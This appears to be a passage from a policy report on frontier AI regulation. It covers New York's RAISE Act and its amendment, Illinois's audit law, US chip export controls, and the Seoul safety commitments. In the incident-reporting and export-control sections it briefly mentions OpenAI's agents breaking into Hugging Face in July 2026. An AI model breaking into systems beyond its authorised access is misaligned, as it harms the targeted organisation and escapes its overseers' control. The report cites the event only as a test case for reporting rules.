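State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored New York's law, known as the RAISE Act. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) from March, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would have protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June, contained neither provision. No one has proven who wanted them removed. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* mistakenly lists an annual audit among the signed law's duties.

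The June bill still barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. The bill did not define "unreasonable", but the Attorney General would have had to bring a civil action, so a court would have made the final decision, as it does when deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care.

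Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the new year. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the statute she signed still defined large developers by their spending on computation, as the June bill had. The June bill and the December statute therefore seem to be the same text, although many December summaries describe the agreed changes as if they were already law. Those changes came in a "chapter amendment", a second law that revises the first. Mondaq reports that Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The table's last column follows the amendment as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it that January.

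| | Draft, March 2025 | Bill passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| What makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
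| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of spending on training computation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of that spending | $30 million | $3 million |

For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million. But the definition of a catastrophe became broader because the casualty threshold was lowered. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the final law, but under the June bill it would have counted only if it also did $1 billion in damage.

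Most of the later changes came from Hochul. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with nearly the exact wording of SB 53. That would have removed the ban on risky releases, cut the penalties and introduced the revenue test. Legislators at first refused, then got the 72-hour deadline restored and secured a new oversight office and two changes of wording. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" catastrophic risks, whereas California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. It is unclear who secured the higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, which California's law lacks.

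The sponsors failed to save the bar or the test based on computing costs. That test would have covered developers that spend heavily on training but earn little, including some in China.

Hochul defended the rewrite as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" in a statement published as EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it made expectations clearer for companies operating across state lines. Gounardes, who had just fought technology and venture capital firms over the bill, accused them of trying to write their own safety laws. His accusation doesn't prove that they drafted Hochul's proposal, but industry did influence the New York law indirectly, because California's legislators had narrowed SB 53 to meet companies' objections before Hochul copied it.

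The amendment also weakened incident reporting, though it kept the three-day deadline. Under the June bill, developers would have had to report a model acting without a user's request, a theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's definition, which mostly requires actual harm. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to New York either, whereas the June bill would probably have required a report.

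### What New York still adds

For the incidents that remain reportable, New York gives developers three days to report, compared with California's 15. The three days start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone its report until it has finished investigating.

Large developers must also register with the state by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Each developer must give the state contact details, pay a share of the cost of oversight and renew its statement at least every two years. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the law includes no power to refuse registration because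 a model is dangerous. The specific penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

New York, like California, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's regulator has set the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

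The summaries and incident reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can issue regulations and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might therefore be able to ask for reports of near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in without a new statute, although developers could dispute that it has this power. From 2028, it must publish a yearly report on incidents and recommend any changes to the law.

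DIGIT is still small. In September 2026 WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Marc Gilman had become DIGIT's first full-time employee, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law, according to the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. DIGIT can draw on other staff in the financial regulator, and the Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November.

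Hochul has also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that it will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. This could give the state technical expertise that a financial regulator lacks. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models, so the depth of its evaluations may depend on their cooperation. A 2026 bill in the New York State Senate, S. 10373, would have outside verifiers check whether developers' public statements and redactions were justified.

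### The audits in Illinois

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 restores what California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives 7 July, but the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that he signed on a Monday, which was the 6th.

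There is a bigger discrepancy over when the law begins. The Daily Herald gives 1 January 2028, while Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) give 1 January 2027. The law takes effect in 2027, but some of its main duties start a year later:

- From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the whistleblower protections apply. Incident reporting has no separate start date, so it presumably begins then too.
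- From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and retain an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The first audit reports may therefore not appear until well into 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

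The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

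These audits check compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules, not whether a model is safe, so a developer that promises little can pass without doing much. But an audit could reveal that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which outsiders could otherwise learn only from a leak or an investigation.

Illinois's audit clause seems to take its wording from New York's abandoned draft. Both texts require a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and both require the lead auditor to sign and certify the results. Illinois added the rules on payment and financial interests. Both states may also have drawn on California's vetoed SB 1047, which had required outside audits too. Either way, legislators seem to have borrowed from one another's bills.

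SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which complicates the idea that companies accept only laws that describe what they already do, though their support doesn't mean they wrote it.

### One standard or three

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard, since developers operate across the country. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". Both have a point, because the laws share their main definitions but differ in how each state finds out what companies are doing.

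| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for frontier developers | More than 10^26 FLOPs | More than 10^26 FLOPs | More than 10^26 FLOPs |
| Threshold for large developers | Also over $500 million in yearly revenue | Also over $500 million in yearly revenue | Also over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
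| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Checker | Cal OES and the Attorney General | DIGIT and the Attorney General | Emergency management agency, Attorney General and, from 2028, independent auditors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

A developer could satisfy most of the duties the laws share by preparing one framework and following the strictest deadline. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to let developers set their own technical thresholds, but a weaker argument against audits, which can check whether a company kept its promises without prescribing them.

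### The federal order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress.

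The order has not stopped either state. New York completed its amendment in March 2026, Illinois passed its law that summer, and New York had opened its registration portal by the end of November. When Hochul signed the bill, Bores claimed that New York had defeated Trump's attempt to stop it, which was premature because the law had not yet taken effect. The order's objection to 50 "discordant" state standards may have encouraged Hochul to align the bill with California's, but no document shows that this was her reason.

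Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those in Illinois. Congress could still override this condition by law.

### Which duties were new

New York's 72-hour reports had no precedent in the early company frameworks, and neither did California's 15-day deadline and risk summaries. Registration, disclosure of owners and fees for oversight also had no voluntary equivalent.

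Audits are a less clear case, since developers had already used outside testers and in 2023 a few European companies had proposed audits of closed models. Illinois added a requirement for a yearly audit, with a published report and a fine for skipping it.

New York's legislature copied its finding about voluntary company frameworks from California, so that finding is not independent evidence. The table covers only what each state added, because the shared rules came from SB 53.

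| Role | RAISE Act: 72-hour reports, registration and DIGIT | SB 315: yearly audits |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | State: the sponsors fought for the deadline and the office | State: sponsors Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Wrote it | State: the deadline was in the first draft, and legislators negotiated the rest with the governor | State: much of the wording matches New York's first draft |
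| Made it binding | State: the legislature and the governor | State: the legislature and the governor |
| Carries it out | Developer: registers and reports from 2027 | Mixed: developers hire and pay the auditors, who do the work from 2028 |
| Checks it | State: DIGIT reviews reports, and the Attorney General can seek penalties | State: the emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive the reports, and the latter can seek penalties |

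## Whether chip export controls count as a catastrophic-risk safeguard

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, eleven months before Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a safety framework. American officials therefore had no company text to copy, unlike the legislators in California, New York and Illinois. If the chip controls are a safeguard against catastrophe, they refute the claims that only developers produced such safeguards and that developers produced them first. It is unclear whether officials meant the controls to prevent a catastrophe or to keep the United States ahead of China.

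### Thresholds, licences and end users

The controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. The rule created separate categories for high-performance chips and computers that contain them, and required exporters to get a licence to send either to China. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips.

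BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. This hypothetical chip can also exchange 5,000 gigabytes of data per second with its memory.

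Under a rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, an application to export a chip to China can get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip below both limits. The hypothetical chip is also below both. If it were 50% faster, its TPP would be 24,000 and BIS would presume denial, however low its memory bandwidth.

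Passing the test only gets the exporter's application considered. The exporter must also certify that exports won't delay any American customer's order, and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips to confirm their performance.

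Other rules depend on who will use a chip. In October 2023, BIS barred chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But that rule did not expressly cover renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could apparently rent time on one in Malaysia.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that a chip is going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from China and certain other countries. That equals 750 of the hypothetical chips. Digitally linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the same service over several buildings.

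The government also tried to control AI models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, so sending them to a data centre abroad could have required a licence. This "AI Diffusion Rule" also expanded the chip controls and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), set security requirements for storing advanced chips.

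### The reasons officials gave

In 2022 BIS justified the controls by citing the role of advanced chips in China's "military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction", and in human rights abuses. When the Diffusion Rule appeared, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could help develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The BIS press release named chemical and biological weapons, according to Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion*.

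| Type of reason | October 2022 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military or strategic advantage | Chips speed up China's military planning and improve its autonomous systems | AI around the world should run on American technology |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Chips improve calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles | AI could help people develop weapons, including chemical and biological ones |
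| Human rights | China uses AI to monitor its citizens | AI aids mass surveillance |
| Other AI risk | None in the rule's statement of reasons | AI could support powerful cyberattacks |

The reasons given for the 2022 and January 2025 controls both include weapons of mass destruction, but only the 2025 concern is clearly a catastrophic risk from AI. In 2022 BIS was worried about a nuclear power using fast computers to model explosions and simulate missiles. Such computers make a weapons programme more effective whether or not they run AI. In January 2025 the worry was that AI itself would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, a risk Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to test for.

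The human rights reason for the 2022 rule, by contrast, concerns a present harm, because China was already monitoring its citizens. If that were the only reason, the rule would fit the common account that governments guard against present harm.

### Stated purpose or actual effect

A safeguard has to be intended as one, so the obvious test is what officials said they wanted export controls to do. This test excludes accidents, such as an electricity shortage that delays a training run, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe but isn't a safety policy.

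However, officials do not always state all their reasons. BIS issues its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it justified the 2022 controls on national security and foreign policy grounds. An official privately worried about runaway AI would have had to make the case in those terms. The absence of that worry from the 2022 rule is therefore only weak evidence that no official had it.

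Judging by effect avoids this problem, and the controls could have a large effect on the most capable models because they limit the computation available for training them. A data centre can provide Chinese companies with at most 750 of the hypothetical chips before the new licence requirement applies. Running continuously, those chips would take more than four years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations and about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

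Reducing China's computing power does not necessarily reduce the risk of catastrophe. It could give American developers time to be careful, or it could push China to build a chip industry beyond the reach of American rules. The controls also don't limit how many chips American developers can buy, even though it was OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Exporters must check where a customer is headquartered but not whether it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, so a careful Chinese laboratory could lose access to chips that a reckless American one can buy.

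Export controls are better judged by their purpose than by their effect on catastrophic risk, partly because that effect is so uncertain and partly because the evidence of purpose goes beyond the preambles. The conditions for selling the H200 are especially informative. BIS wrote that they were intended to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. A cap at half of American shipments fits a concern about who is ahead much better than a concern about a model that can help design a pathogen, because Americans owning twice as many chips would not make such a model safer.

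### From refusal to permission

Most of the Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, with the remote-access rule. The control on model weights is therefore good evidence of what the Biden administration wanted, but it doesn't provide any evidence that the safeguard worked.

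Policy on chips became more permissive too. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS issued its rule the following month. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The United States also imposed a 25% tariff on eligible H200 chips that pass through it on the way to China, which raises revenue without making the chips less dangerous.

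China then restricted the imports itself, because it wanted its companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. In November it stopped shipping these products without explaining why.

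The November rule tightened controls again, on exports as well as renting. It requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for qualifying customers with American headquarters. BIS will decide case by case for data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so even the new rule isn't a ban.

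BIS also claims that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company is "for" that company. According to National Law Review, this will surprise many of the companies involved. Renting had seemed to be allowed because BIS did not state this reading in 2023 and decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

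- Nvidia may not export its more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* explains.
- It may sell the less powerful H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies under licence, but is not shipping any H200s.
- Exporters need a licence to supply data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP.
- The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights no longer exists.

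Congress may go further. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would add controls on chip exports, have support from both parties, and that lawmakers are eager to act before the end of the year. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican representative, expected legislation in the next Congress instead. Neither bill had become law when Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December.

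### Smuggling, renting and the compute gap

The largest smuggling estimate concerns Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Megaspeed sent about $12 billion worth of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. That would be roughly $2.25 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026.

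Megaspeed's role is unproven, and the Justice Department is investigating. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that chips had reached China illegally but that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them. Nvidia did stop selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed prevented it from inspecting some shipments.

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models, which suggested training on Blackwell. The claim and the study may be the same research, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings. Training on Blackwell also wouldn't prove smuggling, because the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

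The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented remotely could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If so, for four years the controls left China a way to get a large share of the computing power they were supposed to deny it. The estimate covers where China's capacity comes from, not how far China is behind the United States.

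Chinese reactions suggest that the controls have some effect. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". In Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no obvious motive to exaggerate the success of American policy, the industry analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for "quite some time". He cited the high cost of large training clusters and said advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck in making chips. Other analysts in the article expect Chinese chips to replace the H200 for inference, which means running models that are already trained. In that case, the controls would hinder the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

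The evidence indicates that the controls have made advanced computing power harder for Chinese companies to obtain but haven't cut it off. No one has shown that the controls have made a catastrophe less likely.

### Chip makers, developers and critics

Nvidia has been the best-known opponent of strict controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China makes companies there dependent on American technology, whereas a ban would force Chinese chip makers to improve. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), critics question whether access to American chips would create that dependence. Nvidia also has a financial interest in selling to China, where Huang values the AI market at $50 billion.

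Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted the opposite in January 2026. He thought selling chips would help China's domestic chip industry and that refusing to sell them was the right strategy. Anthropic is no more disinterested than Nvidia, because it competes with Chinese developers that need those chips.

China's restrictions on the H200 weaken Huang's argument. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing limited them to protect its domestic industry, which suggests that China would try to develop its own chips whether or not the United States sold it any. The restrictions don't prove Amodei right either, because China can't build up its industry with chips it turns away.

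Officials and legislators rarely describe the controls as AI safety policy. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 sales as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The Senate hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), and the committee's chairman opened it by saying that national security had been in jeopardy. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) justifies the November rule by threats to national security and attributes its drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. These statements don't rule out a concern with catastrophe, which is also a matter of national security, but they make competition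 with China the more likely main purpose.

### The five roles in chip export controls

The control on model weights needs its own column because it had a different purpose and nobody enforced it. It is also the only part of the controls with an obvious counterpart in company practice, since Anthropic had already promised in 2023 to protect its weights from theft. But preventing theft is a different task from deciding who may receive weights abroad, and there is no evidence that BIS drew on Anthropic's policy.

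| Role | Chip controls, from October 2022 | Model-weight control, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | State: officials cited their own assessment of China's military use of chips | State: the Biden administration |
| Wrote it | State: BIS, and for the November 2026 rule the Treasury Department and the National Security Council | State: BIS, after consulting other agencies |
| Made it binding | State: BIS, under the Export Control Reform Act | State: BIS, although the next administration declined to enforce it |
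| Carries it out | Chip makers, other exporters and data centres, which screen their customers | Nobody |
| Checks it | State: BIS reviews licence applications and the Justice Department investigates smuggling | Nobody |

The companies that carry out the chip controls aren't frontier developers, so developers get no credit in this entry. How well those companies do the work is in dispute. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive pointed to a team focused on export controls, a new chief compliance officer and Fleet Intelligence, a tool for detecting smuggling. La República reports that Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out AI computing power to use this tool, which lets them verify where each chip is. But KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after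 questioning Nvidia's top lawyer that the company's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip maker.

The government's review of chip exports has weaknesses too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler, the official responsible for reviewing the exports, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

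The state almost certainly produced these controls (more than 95% confidence), but it is much less clear whether they are a safeguard against catastrophe. They are probably best classified as a national-security measure that may also reduce catastrophic risk (about 65% confidence). The main reason for doubt is that BIS cited weapons of mass destruction in 2022, so someone who counts any measure against such weapons as a catastrophic-risk safeguard could reasonably include the chip controls. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is a stronger candidate because of its purpose, but it lapsed before anyone had to comply.

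## The Seoul commitments as company policies written at governments' request

American officials clearly produced the chip export controls, but it is doubtful whether they meant them as a safeguard against catastrophe. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are plainly such a safeguard, but it is less clear who produced them. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. A nonprofit had the idea, companies made the promises, and governments set the deadline. Nine of the twelve existing company frameworks appeared after the summit. If governments deserve the credit for those nine, the main evidence for the split is weaker than it looks.

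### From a nonprofit's idea to a summit

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks, METR introduced the concept in 2023. METR has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic also credited the approach to METR, then called ARC Evals, in its first policy.

The British government soon took up the idea. In early September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, began formal preparations for the AI safety summit Britain would host at Bletchley Park that autumn. Two representatives of the prime minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, started talks with leading AI companies (UK Government, 2023). The same month Donelan asked the companies to publish their safety policies.

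UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company prepares for the dangers of more capable models before it builds them. Others included testing, securing model weights, and marking AI-generated content. The companies published their answers on 27 October. UK Government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six companies, while the page with the policies also lists a seventh, Inflection.

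The government also issued its own paper on good practice that day. One of the practices was responsible capability scaling, in which a company sets out in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify, and at what level of dangerous capability it will slow or pause its work. In its press release, the government said that several companies were already doing this, that other practices in the paper came from academia and civil society, and that the paper was not government policy.

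It is unclear whether Donelan made her request before Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, because the press release gives only the month of the request. Anthropic could hardly have written the policy in the two or three weeks after the talks opened, so the request probably didn't cause it. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks came months later and may have been partly a response to British pressure. After the summit, a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had worked with the companies and encouraged them to publish.

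Much less is known about the bargaining over the Seoul text. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the two governments had "secured" the promises, while AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) classifies the document as proposed by a private-sector company. Neither source names who drafted it. No published draft shows which side wanted the promise to withhold dangerous models, or what anyone gave up to get it.

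One paragraph of the Seoul commitments repeats all eight of the White House commitments of July 2023, in the same order, as "current best practices". The rest closely follows the idea of responsible capability scaling. The wording doesn't show who drafted the document, but whoever did seems to have combined an American text with a British one. The British text described a practice that METR had proposed and Anthropic had adopted, so the main idea probably came from civil society and reached the governments partly through a developer.

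### What the companies promised

The signatories promised three outcomes: to manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open about it with outsiders, including governments. The first outcome has the most substance. To achieve it, each company would:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
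- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reached one;
- keep investing in its ability to do all this.

To be accountable, companies would assign staff and resources to the work. To be open, they would publish how they were carrying out their promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics were involved.

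The companies' strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precaution could make it safe enough. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that would enable a biology student to make a known pathogen, and tests show that its new model would. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter, but testers still get useful instructions in one in twenty attempts. If the company judges that the remaining risk exceeds its threshold, it must not release the model. If no further precaution would reduce the risk enough, it must also stop developing the model.

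In this example, the company chose the threshold, ran the tests, and will decide whether one in twenty is low enough. The Seoul text limits this freedom only a little. Companies should consider input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", when setting thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but no government has to approve one.

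According to the UK Government, 27 countries agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological and chemical weapons. Agreed thresholds would have given governments a substantial role in deciding what the companies' frameworks contain, but each company still relies on thresholds it set itself.

The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

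### Who signed and who published

The UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), recorded four additional signatories on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what each signatory has published.

| Signatories | Published a safety framework | Published a different kind of document | Published neither |
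|---|---|---|---|
| 16 at launch | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| 4 added later | Magic, NVIDIA | None | 01.AI, Minimax |

Twelve of the 20 signatories have therefore done what they promised, including ten of the original 16. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, has published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments.

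Some companies were late. An earlier version of METR's list had only 11 frameworks; NVIDIA's was missing and xAI's was marked as a draft. METR counted 12 by March 2025, but xAI did not finalise its framework until August.

A company that published no framework could argue that it had nothing to assess, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and it had no such model. But it could have published a short framework in case it built one later, as some companies well behind the leaders did. The argument is particularly awkward for Mistral, which later signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which has a similar requirement.

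### Whether the policies are complete

A company could keep its promise to publish by releasing a document with little of the content it had promised at Seoul. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one component of the commitments. This was a strict test, since omitting one component counted as failure, just as publishing nothing did.

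The December 2025 comparison by METR makes it possible to check individual components. The table counts only the twelve published frameworks.

| Promise at Seoul | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
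| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| All four | 6 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contained all four components. These six are half of the companies that published a framework and 30% of the 20 that signed the commitments. The count is generous, because even a mention of vague conditions for halting was enough for that component.

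In a stricter study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI graded the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher proposed the scores for most criteria and another proposed those for governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

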